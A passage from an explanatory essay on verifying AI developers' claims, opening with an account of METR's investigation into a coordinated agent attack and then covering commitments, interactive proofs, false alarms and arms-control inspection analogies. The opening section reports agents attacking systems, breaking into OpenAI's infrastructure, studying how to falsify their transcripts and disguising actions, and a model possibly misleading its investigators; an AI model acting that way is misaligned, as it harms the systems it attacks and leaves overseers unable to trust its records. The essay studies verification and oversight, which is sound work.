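To estimate how much was still missing, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if the team had traced every message, the rule of three would only put the missing share below about 3%. Most of the transcripts also lacked small pieces, so the team believed it had a little over 90% of the activity. Some agents had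 also exchanged data outside the board.

From these records, the team could establish that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The team could also trace how work spread. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent, which suggests a share of about 17% to 48% for the whole group.

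The order of events was harder to recover because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate the times, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so they could test their estimates.

They couldn't rerun anything on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. A month earlier, METR had called the role of training a central question for such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

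Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them. The model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and described another agent's plainly deceptive act too charitably. METR caught these errors but expects there were others, and it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the team. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that nobody could have understood so much data without relying heavily on AI tools.

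OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. It also limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, so the team had to paraphrase others. METR states that the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to keep companies willing to allow such investigations. Some readers who commented on the report on the forum LessWrong thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and one refused to call the report independent.

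OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. The two reports only partly confirm each other, because METR had not seen OpenAI's report or checked its claims, and OpenAI had drawn partly on METR's investigation.

The agents may also have altered the evidence. Some had studied how to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised. The cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot. The team saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing messages on the board, but couldn't rule it out. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. If an outside party had received a hash of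 each message as the agents posted it, the investigators could have checked for later changes.

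## When is a disclosure unfalsifiable?

Even with more staff or better access, METR could not have determined whether agents had edited the message board, because the hashes that should have been made in July can't be created afterwards. A missing commitment, such as these hashes, is one of six common reasons why outsiders can't show a disclosure to be false. M's case contains an example of each.

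### Six causes

Different training histories can leave the same evidence. The developer says it chose the random seed for M's training by chance. If it had instead tried 10,000 seeds and kept the one that suited it, the transcript of the final run and M's weights would be the same. Data forging also relies on different histories leaving the same evidence, but it substitutes training text rather than the seed.

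A developer may claim that something does not exist anywhere, for example that "there is no copy of M outside our data centres". M has about 64 billion weights, so at two bytes each it fits in a 128-gigabyte file, which a thief could carry out on a memory card. Finding one such copy would refute the claim, but a search that finds none rules out copies only in the places searched.

Often only the prover holds the records that could show a disclosure is false. Suppose the developer states that no employee objected to M's release. Any objections would be in its internal messages and its staff's memories, and a customer would see the same product whether or not anyone objected.

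A disclosure can be unfalsifiable because the prover committed to nothing before the question came up. In September, the hospital asks which version of M was answering on 3 June, when a patient received the wrong dose, and the developer sends a log. If the developer published no hash of that log in June, it could have written the log in September.

The decisive test may also need too much computation. The developer claims that no prompt of 100 tokens will switch off M's refusals. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 such prompts, too many to try. A search that doesn't try them all might still find one that works, but the theorems on undetectable backdoors show that for some models no efficient search would.

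Finally, a disclosure may be worded too vaguely to be proved false. "M will not help anyone build a biological weapon" has no fixed meaning until someone defines "help". If M explains how a virus enters a cell, the developer can reply that a textbook does too. The White House Accord has a similar weakness where it says that the companies "believe" they "should" adopt controls. A former US official calls those two words unfalsifiable in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. An unwritten promise is even harder to test. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

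### Who could test the claim?

A customer can't test whether M's staff objected to its release, but the staff know. Nobody can test a promise that has no definite meaning. Calling both claims unfalsifiable hides this difference, which determines whether a new procedure would help.

| Cause | Could anyone test the claim? | What would help | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different histories, same evidence | Not from that evidence alone | Both sides generate the seed together before training | Choices that nobody fixed in advance |
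| Nothing exists anywhere | Anyone who found a counterexample could refute it | Physical measurement at a boundary, and informants | Copies made before monitoring began |
| Only the prover has the records | Yes, its staff and anyone it admits | Random challenges, replay by a rival, and informants | Events that nobody recorded or remembers |
| No earlier commitment | Only if somebody kept an independent copy | Publishing hashes from now on | Everything before the first hash |
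| Too much computation | Not without a shortcut | A narrower claim, or a system designed to allow a proof | The broad claim |
| Vague wording | No | Agreeing on a definition and a test beforehand | Whether the narrower claim covers the danger |

Commitments and random challenges depend on each other. If a developer publishes hashes but never has to reveal the data behind them, it can commit to nonsense. A developer that has to answer challenges without having committed to anything can invent each answer when asked.

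Replay by a rival is useful because the rival wants to find a fault. Suppose M's training transcript contains a lie, which a friendly auditor would report 30% of the time and a competitor 95% of the time. If both would always pass an honest transcript, a pass from the auditor multiplies the odds that the transcript is honest by about 1.4, and a pass from the competitor multiplies them by 20. The competitor might also invent a fault, so the replay has to be exact enough for a referee to settle the dispute by checking one step.

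Physical measurements help when the prover doesn't control the instrument. A protected informant can narrow an otherwise endless search. If the informant says there is a copy of M in the Madrid office, inspectors can test that claim in a day.

The developer may refuse to open its records at all. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that inspectors may presume it hides a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Refusal then has consequences for the developer, provided both sides accepted the rule beforehand.

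### Why unpredictable questions convince

Whoever writes a report chooses which questions to answer. An examiner can learn more by asking questions that the writer could not foresee.

Suppose the developer claims that it can recognise M's replies by a hidden pattern, which it won't reveal. The laboratory prepares 20 texts, secretly tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use a reply from M or a similar reply from another model. It then asks the developer which texts are M's. A developer that can't tell them apart has a 1/2 chance of being right each time, so its chance of getting all 20 right is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. A report that merely listed 20 correct answers wouldn't show that the developer can recognise M's replies, because the report's author could have looked up the answers first.

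The laboratory can't use a transcript of the session to convince anyone else, because the transcript would look the same if the two sides had agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. Readers therefore have to trust the laboratory.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. These turned out to be especially powerful for claims that something does not exist. Suppose a small program has 300 switches, and the developer claims that none of the 2^300 possible settings (about 10^90) causes a fault. One bad setting would be a short disproof. Nobody knows a form of short written proof that works for every true claim of this kind, but an interactive proof takes only 300 rounds:

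1. The two sides turn the program into a polynomial f with 300 variables, which equals 1 for a bad setting and 0 for any other. The claim is now that f adds up to 0 over all the settings. They calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a prime larger than 2^300.
2. The developer sends a polynomial g with one variable. It says that g gives, for each value of switch 1, the sum over all settings of the other 299 switches.
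3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0. It then picks a random number r, sets switch 1 to r, and asks the developer to show that the remaining sum really is g(r).
4. They do the same for every other switch. All 300 then have fixed values, and the verifier calculates f once to check the last answer.

If a bad setting exists, the true sum is not 0, so the developer has to send a false g. As in FlashProve, a false polynomial matches the true one at very few points, so with a random r, the developer almost always has to defend another false statement in the next round, until the verifier's own calculation exposes it. But a developer that knew r in advance could choose a false g that matched the true one at r. Its next statement would then be true, and no later check would fail.

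A 1992 result by Adi Shamir extends this to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the prover has to know the enormous sums. Interaction removes the verifier's need to search 10^90 settings, but it doesn't give M's developer a way to search them.

A document can also be convincing if its author couldn't choose the questions it answers. FlashProve, for example, derives the questions from hashes of the prover's own earlier messages.

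Questioning two provers separately is even more powerful, because neither knows what the other was asked. The staff interviews that Baker and colleagues propose have a similar advantage, because two engineers can agree on a story about M's training but can't rehearse every detail an inspector might ask about.

### When most alarms are false

A good test can fail a dishonest prover and still leave the verifier unsure. Suppose a detector of hidden training catches 99% of the sites that cheat and raises a false alarm at 1% of honest sites. Inspectors use it at 100,000 sites, of which one in 1,000 cheats:

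| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cheating sites | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 honest sites | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. The detector is still very informative, since an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 0.1% to 9%. But honest sites are so common that their rare false alarms outnumber the real ones by about ten to one. If one site in ten cheated, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

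An operator who cheats can therefore blame the detector, and most operators who blame it will be telling the truth. Unless the two sides have agreed on what happens after an alarm, a positive test does not refute the statement "we ran no hidden training". Failing a second detector with the same error rates would raise the probability that a site had cheated to about 91%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes had different causes.

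The usual next step is a visit. If an agreement allowed three visits a year to sites chosen at random from those with alarms, the chance of finding at least one cheat would be about 25%. With seven visits it would be about 48%.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections a year were needed to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, but a visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

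In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this dispute to argue that better assurance exposes more secrets. He points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology.

Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and fermenters in how easy they are to monitor. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Data centres are visible from outside, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. Monitoring whether M's training stayed below a limit could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

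Daley's main claim is that these problems feed each other:

1. A state fears what monitors will learn, so it restricts the data they receive.
2. The missing data leaves doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard.
4. The stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid.

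AI can speed up the cycle. Software that detects a hidden training run can also draw conclusions from data that seems harmless. If M's developer sent a signed "below the limit" message after every run, the dates alone would show how often it trains. A state also has to consider what future software might infer from data its rival has stored.

The 1963 case shows that fear of spying and disagreement over acceptable doubt can block an inspection regime, but Daley gives no example of the whole cycle. The two countries also reached a narrower agreement that did not depend on visits. Governments caught in the same cycle over AI might likewise settle for limiting activities they can already observe.

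Daley proposes slowing the cycle by designing monitors that show whether the inspected side is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The monitors would keep records so that the inspected side could confirm what they reveal. He says that whether this can work against a hostile state is conjecture. He also proposes that experts from both sides test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, but that pace is far too slow for AI.

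### The case that verification can work

In *AI Verification*, an article for the website Lawfare, Harack (2026) accepts the comparison with arms control but is more hopeful, writing that verification "is possible, but it is not trivial". His main reason is that software can check secret data and release only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector who walks through a laboratory remembers what he saw. Both sides can confirm what the program will release by reading it line by line before it touches any secret data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown on a small scale how to run jointly inspected code on private data from several organisations.

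Harack doubts that today's confidential computing would survive a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes that the prover's hardware produce commitments while it works. Later, the prover would bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The centre would check the data against the commitments and run the verifier's tests, which could also stay secret.

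The article builds on *Verification for International AI Governance*, a longer study in which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve fast. They still concluded that states could verify rules for computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but not yet. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect five years of work to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

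This answers one part of Daley's argument well, because a state has less to fear from each check if monitors receive only a yes or no about committed data. It works less well where the verifier must search for undeclared chips, because no program can inspect data that the prover never brings to the neutral centre. Harack also claims too much when he suggests that developers could demonstrate that their models will not lie to customers. Secure hardware can prove that M passed a particular test for lying, but the result has the same limits as any other test of behaviour.

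Rival states have not tested either view in practice. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but these plans include no verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### When partial evidence is enough

One could object that all this sets the standard too high, since people rarely need proof before they act. The hospital should rely on a claim when its odds of being true exceed this ratio:

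harm if the claim is false ÷ benefit if it is true

Suppose the hospital starts at even odds that M is the model answering. A clean result from the text-comparison test is about four times as likely from M as from an altered model, so it raises the odds to about 4 to 1. If M drafts letters that a doctor will reread, a substitute model might do twice as much harm as M does good, so 4 to 1 is enough. If M sets drug doses that nobody checks, the harm might be 1,000 times the benefit, and the hospital would need odds above 1,000 to 1. Five clean results would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 if they were independent, but a provider that recognises the test will pass all five.

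So the objection is right about everyday decisions, but it does not show that unfalsifiable disclosures are useful, because the hospital would still be at even odds after receiving a hundred of them.

Imperfect checks can also deter cheating. If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught, it loses on average by cheating when the penalty is more than nine times the gain. Under California's SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would deter only cheating that gains less than about $111,000, if the fine were the developer's only worry. Mittelsteadt (2021) adds in *AI Verification* that even a check that often fails can discourage potential cheats if they are unsure how likely they are to be caught.

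Mittelsteadt takes his main standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Daley writes "We will not prove the negative" and sets a similar aim for AI. Under this standard, timing matters as much as accuracy. Suppose each monthly inspection has an independent 50% chance of noticing hidden training. Over a year, the inspections would miss a continuous programme only about once in 4,000 times. But M's training took 29 days, and a secret run of that length might be inspected only once and go unnoticed half the time. If the inspectors discovered it a month later, the developer could already have copied the 128-gigabyte file.
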